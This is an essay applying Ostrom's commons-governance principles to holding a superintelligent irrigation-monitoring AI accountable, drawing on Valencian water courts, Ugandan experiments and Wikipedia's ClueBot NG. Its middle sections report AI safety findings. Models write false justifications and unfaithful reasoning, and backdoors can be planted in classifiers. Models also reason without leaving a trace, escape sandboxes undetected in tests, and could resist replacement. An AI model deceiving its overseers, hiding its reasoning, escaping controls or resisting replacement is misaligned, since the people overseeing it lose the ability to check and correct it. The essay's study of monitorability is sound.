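# Holding a superintelligent monitor accountable to the community it watches

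## Ostrom's two conditions and a monitor nobody can inspect

A common-pool resource, such as irrigation water, a fishing ground or a mountain pasture, is one that each person's use depletes and that is hard to exclude people from. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share such a resource will ruin it, because a herder who adds a cow to a common pasture keeps the whole gain and bears only a fraction of the damage. Many readers concluded that only state control or private ownership could prevent this. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, collected cases that contradicted this conclusion. Swiss and Japanese villagers had managed their own meadows and forests for generations, and irrigators in Spain and the Philippines had done the same with their canals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom asked what these long-lived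 arrangements had in common.

Ostrom answered with eight design principles. (1) The resource has clear boundaries, and it is clear who may draw on it. (2) The rules on taking fit local conditions and match what each user must contribute in labour, materials or money. (3) Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. (4) The monitors, who check both the state of the resource and the users' conduct, are users themselves or answer to the users. (5) Users who break a rule face graduated sanctions that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. (6) Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally. (7) Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own institutions. (8) Where the commons is part of a larger system, people organize all these activities in nested layers. Ostrom called the list speculative and would not yet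 say that any of the principles was necessary. A later summary, the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, adds that failed commons usually lack these features.

### Why users keep the rules

Principles 4 and 5 deal with getting people to keep rules they have agreed to, such as a water rota that is easy to accept in spring but hard to follow in a dry August. To explain why people do keep them, Ostrom borrowed the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who used it to describe taxpayers. Taxpayers mostly pay without anyone standing over them, but only while they trust their rulers to keep their side of the bargain and other taxpayers to pay too. Punishing the cheats who are caught maintains that trust, and in Levi's theory a ruler normally does the punishing. In Ostrom's cases, no outside authority was present enough to enforce the rules from day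 to day, so the users did it themselves. This was puzzling because, as the philosopher Jon Elster had pointed out, punishing burdens the punisher while the benefit is spread thinly over everyone.

Part of Ostrom's solution is that monitoring can take almost no extra effort. When farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the one whose turn is ending would like a few more minutes, but the next is already waiting by the gate. Each deters the other from cheating just by being there. The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, get the same effect at sea. Each September, around a hundred of them draw lots for named fishing spots, then move along one spot a day so that everyone gets a turn at the good ones. A fisher who sneaks into a good spot will meet the person whose turn it is, who has good reason to arrive early. The fishers settled the few breaches by talking at the coffeehouse.

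Monitoring also benefits the farmer who does it, which earlier theory had missed. Finding a cheat benefits everybody, but a farmer who will keep the rules only if others do also gains from an inspection that finds no cheating, by learning that it is safe to go on complying. The older models counted such an inspection as wasted effort.

The same reasoning explains why first penalties are mild. A watcher who finds a normally reliable neighbour taking water in a bad week also learns the circumstances, and may be in the same position next year. A small fine stops the breach and hurts the offender's reputation. The offender also sees that anyone else who tried it would probably get caught, which is a reason to trust the system more. A large fine on someone in real trouble is likely to cause resentment. Penalties increase for people who keep offending, up to banishment in extreme cases.

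Monitoring takes judgement. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka cut wood illegally. The inspectors kept quiet because they sympathized and expected the hardship to pass, and the commons survived. In Shiwa, during a severe drought, one breached dike could have ruined other farmers and even the guards were tempted, so all the adult men patrolled together every night.

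Ostrom also worked out what happens when an outside agency enforces the rules with imperfect information. Two herders share a meadow. If both respect its limit, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns 0. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1, so each herder earns more by overgrazing, whatever the other does. An agency then sets a fine of 2 for overgrazing. It has probability *y* of fining a herder who overgrazed and probability *x* of wrongly fining one who did not. A herder whose partner keeps the limit earns an average of 10 − 2*x* by keeping it too and 11 − 2*y* by breaking it. He does better by keeping it only if *y* − *x* is greater than one half, and the same condition holds if his partner overgrazes. An agency that is equally accurate about herders who overgraze and herders who don't must therefore be right more than 75 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent,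 both herders overgraze and are usually fined, which leaves them worse off than with no agency.

By the same arithmetic, the agency needs to be right only 55 per cent of the time if the fine is 10, but if the fine is 1, even a perfect agency gives users no positive reason to hold back. So the small first fines in Ostrom's cases probably did not work by deterrence alone. If her account is right, they worked because most users were already willing to comply and mainly wanted evidence that others were complying too.

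### An irrigation district with an AI at the gates

Suppose 1,000 households in an irrigation district draw water from one canal. Each household has a metered gate and a weekly share of the water. The households have voted on the shares and on penalties that start with a warning and rise to increasingly long gate closures. An AI reads the meters, names the households that took too much, and closes their gates. Suppose also that this AI is a superintelligence, meaning that it far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

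A community has good reasons to want such a monitor. It watches every gate at once and has no relatives on the canal to favour. It should also comfortably exceed Ostrom's threshold of 75 per cent accuracy, and it would need to. If 40 of the 1,000 households overdraw in some week, a monitor that is right three times in four catches 30 of them and wrongly punishes 240 of the other 960. Such a monitor might still deter overuse in a two-herder game, but I doubt any real community would tolerate that many wrongful punishments.

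The drawback is that farmers no longer wait by the neighbour's gate, where they used to see whether others were complying without any extra effort. Each household now relies on the AI for that evidence, and so for its belief that the others are complying. If the AI's reports are wrong, households may keep sharing with people who are stealing from them, or lose faith in neighbours who are honest. Quasi-voluntary compliance therefore depends on whether the households can hold the AI to account.

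A monitor is accountable to its users when they can find out that it erred, it must give them reasons when they ask, and they can impose a consequence on it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's fourth principle to AI as transparency and auditability, meaning that outsiders can check where data came from and how a model behaves. This helps users find errors but does little for the other two requirements, since a district can publish a perfect log of every gate closure and still have no way to make anyone explain a bad one or face a consequence for it.

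Superintelligence makes a monitor's mistakes harder to detect, though some more than others. A household that kept to its share knows when the AI has accused it falsely, but no household is in a position to notice an offender the AI overlooked. Errors about the resource may be worse. Ostrom's monitors also check the condition of the commons, and if the AI misjudges how much water the canal can supply, it gets every household's share wrong, so comparing shares with a neighbour wouldn't reveal the error. Checking that estimate would take the kind of expertise the district turned to the AI for.

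Current AI models will explain anything on request, but the explanation may have little to do with the decision. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an experiment from April 2025 in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications. These models are now old, and a more capable one would presumably write more convincing justifications, so a household disputing a closure could lose an argument it ought to win.

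Imposing consequences on the AI is also hard because it has no wages to lose. The Spanish irrigators in Ostrom's book could fire a guard who slacked, and he would lose his wages. The households can fine the AI's supplier, if there is one. They can also replace the AI, but only if they can still run the canal without it and it does not use its control of the gates to stop them. If they hire someone to watch the AI, the same three questions apply to that person.

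### Secrecy, complexity and reasoning without a trace

Households may be unable to see how the AI decides, and the remedy depends on the reason. The supplier may be keeping the code and records secret, in which case a contract or a court can compel disclosure. Or the system may be uninspectable, meaning that households could not establish the reasons for a decision even with full access.

Complexity can have that effect even if the supplier hands over the whole model, because the households would own billions of numbers that nobody can read as a reason for closing a gate. The volume of activity adds to the difficulty. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher who said that AI agents now generate so much activity that people cannot realistically monitor them without using more AI. The researcher was commenting on an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging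 Face, an online AI library.

For a few years, people could partly get around complexity by reading a language model's "chain of thought", the intermediate steps it wrote out in ordinary words while working on a hard problem. Another program could read them too. The hint experiment showed that this text was not guaranteed to record the model's real reasons, but it was often informative. A model that does the same work internally leaves no text to read, so disclosure cannot help.

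In *On monitorability of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the most sweeping case that no amount of effort will be enough to monitor advanced AI. He considers a system highly monitorable only if an observer can accurately predict, for every input, which advanced capabilities it might show, and he argues that no observer, human or machine, can do this for advanced AI. Models acquire skills that nobody trained them for or thinks to test. The only way to learn what some complex systems will do is to run them. A system that recognises observation may behave well only while it is being watched, as Volkswagen's engines did in emissions tests, and a long record of good conduct does not rule out a later turn against its operators.

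His most precise argument draws on work by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that whoever trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, can plant a backdoor in it. Someone with the secret key can then flip the result by altering an input very slightly. In the strongest version, a person with the complete code cannot tell the tampered classifier from one without a backdoor. In the irrigation district, a dishonest supplier could sell a key to one household. That household's doctored meter readings would always pass, and disclosing the full code would not reveal the backdoor.

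Still, Yampolskiy's conclusion concerns predicting capabilities before they appear, while the households only want to know whether the AI was right to close one particular gate last Tuesday. People check single decisions all the time without being able to predict everything the decision-maker might do. An engineer can put a second meter on the pipe, for example. Yampolskiy's argument does limit how far such checks reach, because a hundred correct closures do not show that the next will be correct, especially if the AI can tell which ones an engineer is going to check. He lists partial measures that remain possible, including complete logs, AIs that check one another, and deliberate attacks to expose weaknesses.

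### How readable current models are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, defines monitorability more practically than Yampolskiy does, as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. AISI's monitor is usually a second AI that reads what a working AI does and writes, whereas in the canal district the AI is itself the monitor and the households want to watch it. The findings bear on how well anyone could watch it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind the post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

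凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate analysis, used a broader set of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes; its authors had earlier forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI does not estimate how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

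OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The trend may well continue. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. They expect written reasoning to become a weaker basis for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

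Even when a model writes out its reasoning, reading it does not always help a checker. In an AISI security simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra read records of runs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has explained why, and in other researchers' tests the reasoning helped. But a plausible story can evidently lead a checker to drop a correct suspicion, and the households would be weaker checkers than GPT-6.2 Astra.

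AISI also had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with safeguards off, so the 45 per cent is better evidence of ability than of inclination. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This offers the district limited reassurance, because an AI could favour one household without any complicated action, just by leaving a name off the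 week's list.

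## Water guards in Spain and elected enforcers in Uganda

A human guard can also leave a name off the list. Farmers around the Spanish city of Valencia have employed guards on their canals for centuries and have found several ways to catch one who plays favourites. In May 1435, 84 irrigators from two of the canals met at a monastery to approve written rules on who had a right to water, how to share it in good years and bad, which officials to elect and what fines to charge. Many of the rules were older customs. Ostrom thought farmers there had been meeting to revise their rules for at least 550 years, and probably for nearly 1,000.

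### Who watches whom in Valencia

Valencia gets little rain, and for most of its history no dam evened out the flow of its river, the Turia. Eight main canals carry the water to some 16,000 hectares, where more than 80 per cent of the farms are smaller than one hectare. In the rare years when water is plentiful, farmers can take what they like. Usually the water is low and they take turns, from the head of each channel to its tail. When the water reaches a farmer's gate, he opens it and takes as much as his crops need, as long as he wastes none. Nobody knows exactly when his turn will come, because that depends on how much the farmers ahead of him use. If he isn't ready when the water arrives, he has to wait for the next round, so as his turn approaches he works near the canal, where he can watch both the guards and the farmers ahead of him.

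These guards, called ditch-riders, patrol the canals and work for the syndic, the canal's chief executive. The farmers on each canal elect their syndic every two or three years, and he must own and farm land there. He appoints the ditch-riders, levies fines and settles day-to-day disputes over water. In a severe drought he also decides the order and length of the farmers' turns to take water, based on whose crops are in the worst state. He has to consult an executive committee, which the farmers also elect, with delegates from each major part of the canal.

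Every Thursday morning the syndics of seven canals sit as a water court outside the Apostles' Door of the city's cathedral. A farmer can bring a complaint there against another farmer, a ditch-rider or a syndic. There are no lawyers. The presiding officer questions the people involved, and the court decides on the spot under the rules of the canal concerned. The syndic of that canal takes no part in the decision. Many other farmers come to watch.

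This arrangement makes the guards accountable in all three respects. Farmers can find out what a ditch-rider did because they are already at the canal, and they can make him explain it in front of the neighbours within a week. They also pay him, and a syndic who lets him allocate water unfairly can lose respect and his own job. In another case from Ostrom's book, a "beaver boss" among the Chisasibi Cree, who hunt and fish around James Bay in Canada, had to give up his position because he had neglected to remove his traps at the end of the season.

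A weakness of the Valencian court is that its judges are all syndics, so a farmer who complains about his syndic faces that man's colleagues. The crowd is probably his best protection. Murcia, further south, deals with this partly by lottery. Its irrigators put the names of all the syndics and inspectors into two bowls and draw a new court of five syndics and two inspectors each month. The farmers of each canal section in Murcia also nominate their own guards, usually people from that section.

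Farmers did not run every canal in the region this way. Guinot Rodríguez, in *Irrigation and Political Power in the Medieval Kingdom of Valencia*, distinguishes three types of water governance in the thirteenth to fifteenth centuries. Town councils controlled some systems.

### The fine books of Castellón

Castellón, north of Valencia, had a similar irrigation system, and two of its officials' books of fines survive. The historian Thomas Glick studied them, and Ostrom used his figures. Officials recorded 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the other third. In 42 per cent of the cases, someone had tried to get water illegally, for example by taking it out of turn or by force. In the rest, someone had harmed others by wasting water or by flooding places such as roads or fallow fields.

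Ostrom used these numbers to estimate how often people kept the rules. Castellón had about 1,000 households. If a full rotation took about two weeks, each household had around 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in all. The books list about 200 thefts a year, or 0.8 per cent of those chances. Guards must have missed some, but even if the true number was four times as high, farmers would have kept the rules about 97 per cent of the time.

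The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a chance to steal. Counted per household, 200 thefts a year is one for every five households, which sounds much less orderly. Castellón had many small offences but few habitual offenders. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appeared in the book only once. In 1486, one man made five accusations of theft and faced 13, but more than half of those 18 incidents were between members of the same two families, and such feuds were rare.

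The permitted fines were high, but people paid "a few pennies at the most", in Glick's words. The amount varied with the seriousness of the offence and the state of the economy, and probably with what the offender could afford. Glick thought the low fines made a rigid system more flexible. A farmer whose crop was about to die could take water out of turn, pay a few pennies and suffer some embarrassment. If he cheated seriously or defied a ditch-rider, he went before the king's court, so everyone knew what would not be tolerated. The small fines for damage to a neighbour's field also settled grievances before they turned into feuds. A low fine deters people less if they expect to escape detection, but in Castellón about a third of the irrigators would have had a brush with a guard in any one year.

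The syndic kept two-thirds of each fine and the accuser received the rest, which rewarded both vigilance and false accusation. *Punishment*, a review of research on why people punish, describes a Liberian experiment in which punishment by leaders raised cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee but not when they profited from punishing. Castellón may have avoided the problem because a false accusation would have earned only a few pennies, which was hardly worth the trouble. In some other irrigation systems, farmers paid guards a share of the crop at the end of the year, which gave the guards a reason to keep the water flowing reliably to everyone.

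### Graduated penalties in 24 other commons

The Castellón evidence comes from two surviving books in one town. De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) made a wider comparison in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, using the written rules of 24 commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, some with records spanning more than 600 years. They coded whether each rule carried a penalty and, if so, what kind. They called a penalty "graduated" if it rose with the number or seriousness of offences, and "differentiated" if it depended on the circumstances or the offender, such as a higher fine at night or for an official.

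| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commons studied | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules with a penalty attached | 42% | 45% | 79% |
| Share of graduated sanctions | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Share of differentiated sanctions | 1% | 27% | 0% |

More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules had no penalty at all, and graduated penalties were uncommon everywhere. The Dutch often used them against immediate dangers. In Coevorden, the common that used them most, 25 graduated penalties dealt with unbranded horses, badly buried carcasses or neglected fences and ditches. An owner who put unbranded animals on the pasture there paid one daalder. He paid another if he had still not branded them eight days after a warning, and after a third warning he lost the animals.

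De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions mattered less than Ostrom suggested. They think self-government explains the difference between the countries. Dutch users made their rules in their own assemblies and Spanish villagers made theirs in village councils, while in England the local manor court set the rules, and ordinary users had less influence there. People who had helped make a rule may have needed less threat of punishment to keep it. This fits Ostrom's idea of quasi-voluntary compliance quite well, though it counts against her fifth principle. The difference could also arise because courts tend to write down penalties.

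These data cover only what commoners wrote down, not what guards did when they caught someone. In Castellón, the official tariff set high fines but people actually paid a few pennies, so a historian who had only the tariff would be misled. The archives also contain no trace of gossip and shaming, which may have come before any fine. De Moor and colleagues looked for commons that had lasted at least 180 years (although the English ones in their table averaged only 154), so they could not compare long-lived commons with ones that collapsed early. The data do show that a commons can last for centuries with hardly any graduated penalties in its written rules, which is a problem for anyone who treats Ostrom's list as a checklist. They do not show whether guards went easy on first offenders.

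One Dutch rule is more relevant here than any of the averages because it penalised monitors for letting a breach pass, the monitoring error that is hardest to notice. In 1704 the users of a common called Raalterwoold banned grazing and sod-cutting on part of their marshland, with a fine of two gold guilders for each offence. Sworn officials who failed to report an offender had to pay four times that amount.

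### An experiment with elected monitors in Uganda

The Valencian farmers elect their syndic, but they also watch him, pay him and take him to court, so we can't tell from their history how much the election alone contributes. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, isolated the effect of election in an experiment with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 cooperatives. Grossman (2011), in *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*, describes the experiment in detail. The farmers already faced a cooperation problem at home. Their cooperatives could get better prices by selling members' crops in bulk, but any member could sell to a middleman instead.

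About ten farmers played at a time. In each round, every player received ten coins, worth about half a day's wage, and secretly decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and divided it equally among the players. With ten players, each coin contributed earned the group two coins but returned only a fifth of a coin to the farmer who gave it. If everybody contributed everything, each farmer ended the round with 20 coins. If one farmer kept all ten coins while the other nine contributed theirs, he ended with 28 and the others with 18 each.

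Some groups played six rounds like this. In other groups, one player became the monitor after two rounds. These groups differed only in whether they chose the monitor by drawing lots or by secret ballot. From then on the monitor stayed out of the fund, received ten coins a round and could spend one of them to take three from a player who had contributed too little. Everybody could see which contributions the monitor punished, but nobody, including the monitor, knew who had made them.

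Groups with a monitor drawn by lot contributed 15 per cent more than groups with no monitor. Groups with an elected monitor contributed 25 per cent more than groups with no monitor, and 9 per cent more than the lottery groups. Much of this 9 per cent difference appeared in the first round after the vote, before any monitor had punished anyone. Later, players who lost coins as punishment raised their next contribution by almost one coin on average under an elected monitor, compared with 0.57 of a coin under a monitor drawn by lot.

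The fine alone was too small to explain how much the farmers gave. A player interested only in money would give at most three coins to avoid a three-coin fine. Farmers under a monitor gave around half of their ten coins on average, so many of them were evidently willing to cooperate for other reasons, as Ostrom's account of small fines would predict.

Grossman attributes the extra 9 per cent to legitimacy, meaning that people feel more obliged to obey someone they have chosen. The main rival explanation, that voters picked better monitors, has little support. Voters favoured men and people who were wealthier, more educated or born in the village, but none of these traits in a monitor predicted how much the group contributed. The winners weren't especially generous either. Just before the vote they had contributed 3.5 coins on average, against 5.0 for those later chosen as monitors by lot.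 The voters couldn't have known this, because contributions were secret.

Elected monitors may also have been stricter, which may explain a little of the effect after the first round but can't explain the jump before anyone had been punished. By the last round, they were still punishing larger contributions than the lottery monitors were, but their groups were also contributing more. When Grossman matched monitors who had faced similar sets of contributions, both kinds punished about equally many players, though the elected ones required somewhat larger contributions to avoid punishment in three of the four rounds.

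*The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri 2012) examined whether the same farmers' behavior in the game was related to their behavior in ordinary life. In the groups with elected monitors, farmers who sold through their cooperative at home also contributed more in the game. Grossman also found that members who knew how their cooperative chose its manager were about 12 percentage points more likely to sell through it. For members who got receipts for their crops, which let them check the manager's sums, the difference was more than 13 points. Selling through the cooperative may well be the cause of both patterns, because a member who never does so has no occasion to receive a receipt and little reason to learn how the manager was chosen.

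### Where elections made no difference

Other researchers have not reliably found the same effect. Castillo, Xu and Zhang (2017), in *Institutional Legitimacy and Public Goods Games*, compared elected and appointed enforcers among university students in China. They ran two experiments with different costs of punishment and found no statistically significant difference in contributions in either. In some sessions the computer appointed the enforcer at random. In others it used odds based on whom earlier groups had elected, so that appointed enforcers would resemble elected ones, but this made no difference either.

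The results may conflict for several reasons. Ugandan monitors stayed out of the common fund, whereas the Chinese enforcers remained ordinary members of a group of five, with their own money at stake, and the whole group bore the cost of a punishment. The Ugandans were also voting among people from neighbouring villages who belonged to the same cooperative, and they had experience of elected managers. The Chinese experiment was the weaker test. Castillo and colleagues calculated that their main experiment had only a 63 per cent chance of detecting so small an effect. But a later paper, Castillo and Hamman's *Political Accountability and Democratic Institutions* (2020), cites another team that also found no significant difference, and calls the evidence inconclusive. The two Ugandan papers report the same experiment, so their agreement doesn't settle the matter.

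A vote also seems to help most when people are already willing to cooperate. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) sorted participants into cooperative and uncooperative groups. The uncooperative groups generally followed demanding rules when the experimenters imposed them with high punishments, but cooperation failed when such groups had to vote on their own rules. They voted on rules and penalties, not enforcers, but a district full of people who want to overdraw water might be just as unlikely to vote for a strict monitor.

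People who want to cooperate but dislike punishing can benefit a great deal from choosing someone else to do it. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), participants could transfer their power to punish to one another. Cooperative players who did not punish gave their power to players who would. Groups that could do this kept cooperating, while groups in which everyone punished separately did not. Farmers do something similar when they hire a ditch-rider.

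Letting people choose their monitor therefore helps in some settings and makes little or no difference in others. Even the Ugandan experiment provides little evidence about accountability, because the farmers voted only once and could not remove a bad monitor. The monitor also saw every contribution exactly, so it could not wrongly accuse anyone of giving too little, a mistake that an AI in charge of canal gates could make.

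### An AI in the guard's place

If the 1,000 households of the irrigation district replaced their ditch-riders with the AI, they could keep some of the Valencian arrangements. They would still pay for the monitor, though the money would go to its supplier, and they could choose how to pay. Paying the supplier a cut of the fines would be a bad idea for the reasons the Liberian experiment suggests. A share of the harvest would be better because it would give the supplier a reason to keep the canal working. But it would not protect individual households, because an AI that took water from one farm and gave it to another could leave the total harvest unchanged.

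The AI would also lose nothing by punishing. A Ugandan monitor gave up a coin for each punishment, and a ditch-rider who fined his neighbours had to go on living among them. *Costly Punishment Increases Prosocial Punishment by Designated Punishers*, a laboratory study, found that people with the power to punish used it more for the good of the group when they had to give something up to use it. The district could charge the supplier a small fee for each gate closure, but the people in the study cared whether others thought their power legitimate, and a supplier might close fewer gates, including those it ought to close.

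The Thursday court would need few changes. The district could publish every closure and hold a weekly hearing where any household could contest one before a bench of other farmers, perhaps drawn by lot as in Murcia. This would work well for plain questions of fact, such as whether a gate was open on Tuesday night, but badly for the decisions a syndic makes in a drought. When a syndic gives one farmer's onions priority over another's potatoes, the judges are farmers who can go and look at both fields. An AI might base the same decision on a forecast of soil moisture across the whole district for the next month, and the judges couldn't tell a good forecast from a biased one.

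Households could also elect the AI, by voting among suppliers or models. Nobody in the experiments above voted for a machine, so we can only guess whether a vote would make people more willing to obey one. The Ugandan farmers cooperated more under elected monitors, even though these monitors were no more public-spirited than unelected ones and punished in much the same way. A vote may therefore increase obedience without improving the monitor, and a household that feels bound by its own choice may be slower to suspect an error. This hardly matters with a ditch-rider, whose errors are easy to see, but a vote could give households confidence in an AI that they have no way to check.

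The effect may not last either. In *Inherited Institutions*, Langenbach and Tausch (2017) had one group of participants adopt or reject a system of fines by majority vote, then passed the result on to a second group. Democratic adoption did not by itself make the system more effective for the second group. A district that voted for its AI once and kept it for 30 years would probably have to vote again to keep the effect.

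Most of the features that don't carry over to an AI monitor are ones that nobody in Valencia had to design. Farmers could see the guards at work, and could judge what they saw because they knew as much about water as the guards did. The syndic depended on the same canal as the farmers, and dozens of their neighbours could have taken over his job. None of this holds for an AI that sets the gates according to thousands of readings.

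The households could recover some of the visibility by choosing simpler rules. In Murcia and nearby Orihuela, each farmer has a fixed period in which to take water, so anyone with a clock can see whether a gate is open at the wrong time. Fixed periods are less flexible than Valencia's rotation, and far less efficient than a schedule a superintelligence could work out from the readings. But if the AI worked within them, a household could catch both a neighbour who cheats and a monitor that lets him. The district would give up some water, which might be hard to defend in a dry year.

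The district could also let farmers keep reporting breaches. In Castellón, farmers made a third of the accusations, which gave a rough check on what the guards missed. Suppose households, without seeing the AI's list, report 20 genuine breaches over a season, and 18 of them are on it. The AI is then probably catching about nine in ten of the breaches that households can notice. For the two it missed, the district could follow Raalterwoold's rule and charge the AI's supplier four times the offender's fine. The estimate depends on people still walking along the canal, and it doesn't cover breaches that only the AI can see.

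## Machine monitors on Wikipedia and in Peruvian forests

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have long used programs to catch people who damage articles, and from 2018 some indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon received satellite alerts about tree felling on their land. Few people in either group could explain how their detector works, but both groups still control theirs, mostly by having it flag suspected breaches and letting people decide on any serious penalty.

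Wikipedia's rules against vandalism depend on monitoring and graduated sanctions, much as a canal's rules do. Wikipedia isn't a common-pool resource in Ostrom's sense, because reading an article doesn't use it up, but vandals use up the time of the volunteers who repair their damage.

### ClueBot NG and its limit on false accusations

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and some people vandalize them by deleting paragraphs or inserting obscenities. ClueBot NG, a program that volunteers wrote and began testing in 2010, looks for vandalism and reverts it, often within seconds, by restoring the previous version of the article. It also leaves a warning on the editor's talk page, where anyone can read it.

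The core of the bot is a neural network, a program that its operators trained on examples of edits people had labelled as good or as vandalism. The network scores each new edit using measurements of the text and of the editor's record, and a higher score means the edit more closely resembles past vandalism. If the score passes a threshold, the bot reverts the edit, unless one of a few later checks stops it. The bot has no list of forbidden words, and the operators often can't say why a particular edit scored high. One critic complained that the bot was a "black box".

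To choose the threshold, the operators first set a limit on false positives, the share of good edits that the bot treats as vandalism. Then they run the bot on labelled edits held out from training, and set the threshold so that the share of good edits scoring above it just reaches the limit. With a limit of 0.25 per cent and 4,000 good edits in the sample, ten good edits may score above the threshold. In 2010, over half of the vandalism scored above the threshold, so the bot caught it.

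Editors argued about this limit in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010). The operators had started at 0.5 per cent and soon halved it. One editor pointed out that even 0.25 per cent sounded better than it was. Suppose a tenth of all edits are vandalism and the bot catches 60 per cent of them. Out of 20,000 edits, it reverts 1,200 of the 2,000 bad ones and 45 of the 18,000 good ones, so one revert in 28 is a mistake. The table adds a looser and a stricter limit, with invented catch rates of 70 and 40 per cent to illustrate that a stricter limit catches less vandalism.

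| Limit on false positives | Vandalism caught | Vandalism missed | Good edits reverted | Share of reverts that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 1,400 | 600 | 90 | 6.0% |
| 0.25% | 1,200 | 800 | 45 | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 1,200 | 18 | 2.2% |

In this example, going from 0.25 to 0.1 per cent spares 27 good edits and lets through another 400 bad ones, or about 15 for each good edit spared. Editors can debate whether that trade-off is fair without knowing anything about neural networks. Critics of the bot thought newcomers were unlikely to come back if it removed their first contribution after three seconds. The operators answered that the bot freed volunteers to write articles, and that people also made mistakes when reverting edits by hand.

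After more complaints, the operators raised the threshold until none of the 963 good edits in their test sample scored above it. They estimated that the bot would now mistake about 0.1 per cent of good edits for vandalism. The sample was too small to establish that rate, as they had warned. A bot with a true error rate of 0.25 per cent would make no mistakes on a sample of that size about 9 per cent of the time.

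With a fixed limit, the share of accusations that are wrong also rises as offences become rarer. If only 2 per cent of edits were vandalism, and the bot still caught 60 per cent of it, about one revert in six would be wrong. In the irrigation district, where 960 of the 1,000 households keep to their shares in a given week, a limit of 0.25 per cent would mean two or three false accusations, compared with the 240 made by the monitor that was right three times in four.

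The same kind of limit applies to Automoderator, which has begun to replace volunteers' bots on some other wikis. Engineers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, estimated that a score threshold of 0.65 gives an error rate of about 10 per cent and a threshold of 0.87 about 1 per cent. They planned to show each community how Automoderator compared with its existing bot before asking the community to switch.

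### Who answers for the bot

As of May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that need human attention, including spelling corrections. It makes an exception for bots that deal with vandalism, if the community accepts their rate of false positives. Anyone who wants to run a bot must publicly describe its task and show that other editors want it done. The Bot Approvals Group, whose members the community approves, then usually orders a short trial, and any editor can comment on the results. Approval covers only the task described.

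The operator must repair any damage the bot causes and answer complaints promptly. Under the policy, operators should not reply from the bot's own account, so an editor with a complaint should always deal with a person. Operators don't have to publish their code, although the policy encourages it. Publishing the code matters less because the bot's edits are public. Each article's history shows the old and new versions side by side, and an editor who disagrees with a revert can undo it.

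Editors can also report false positives to the bot's operators. One newcomer in 2010 found the procedure so daunting that they gave up, and suspected that most others would too. A count of reports therefore understates the bot's errors, so it is better to measure them on a labelled sample. Critics wanted the operators to answer every report individually, as volunteers did for another of Wikipedia's automatic filters.

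The bot does not revert the same editor on the same article twice in one day, so anyone it has wrongly reverted can make the edit again. Vandals can do the same, and the operators admitted that the bot missed a fair amount of repeat vandalism as a result. They were reluctant to explain the rule too clearly in the warnings, since vandals read those too. The newcomer who gave up on the report form hadn't realised they could redo the edit.

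If a bot misbehaves, editors can use the stop button that many operators provide, or ask an administrator to block it. Administrators are experienced editors with extra powers granted by the community. During the 2010 argument over false positives, one user switched ClueBot NG off, then back on about a day later. For longer disagreements, any editor can request a public review of a bot's approval, which may end with new conditions or with the bot losing its permission to run.

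### Warnings from machines, blocks from people

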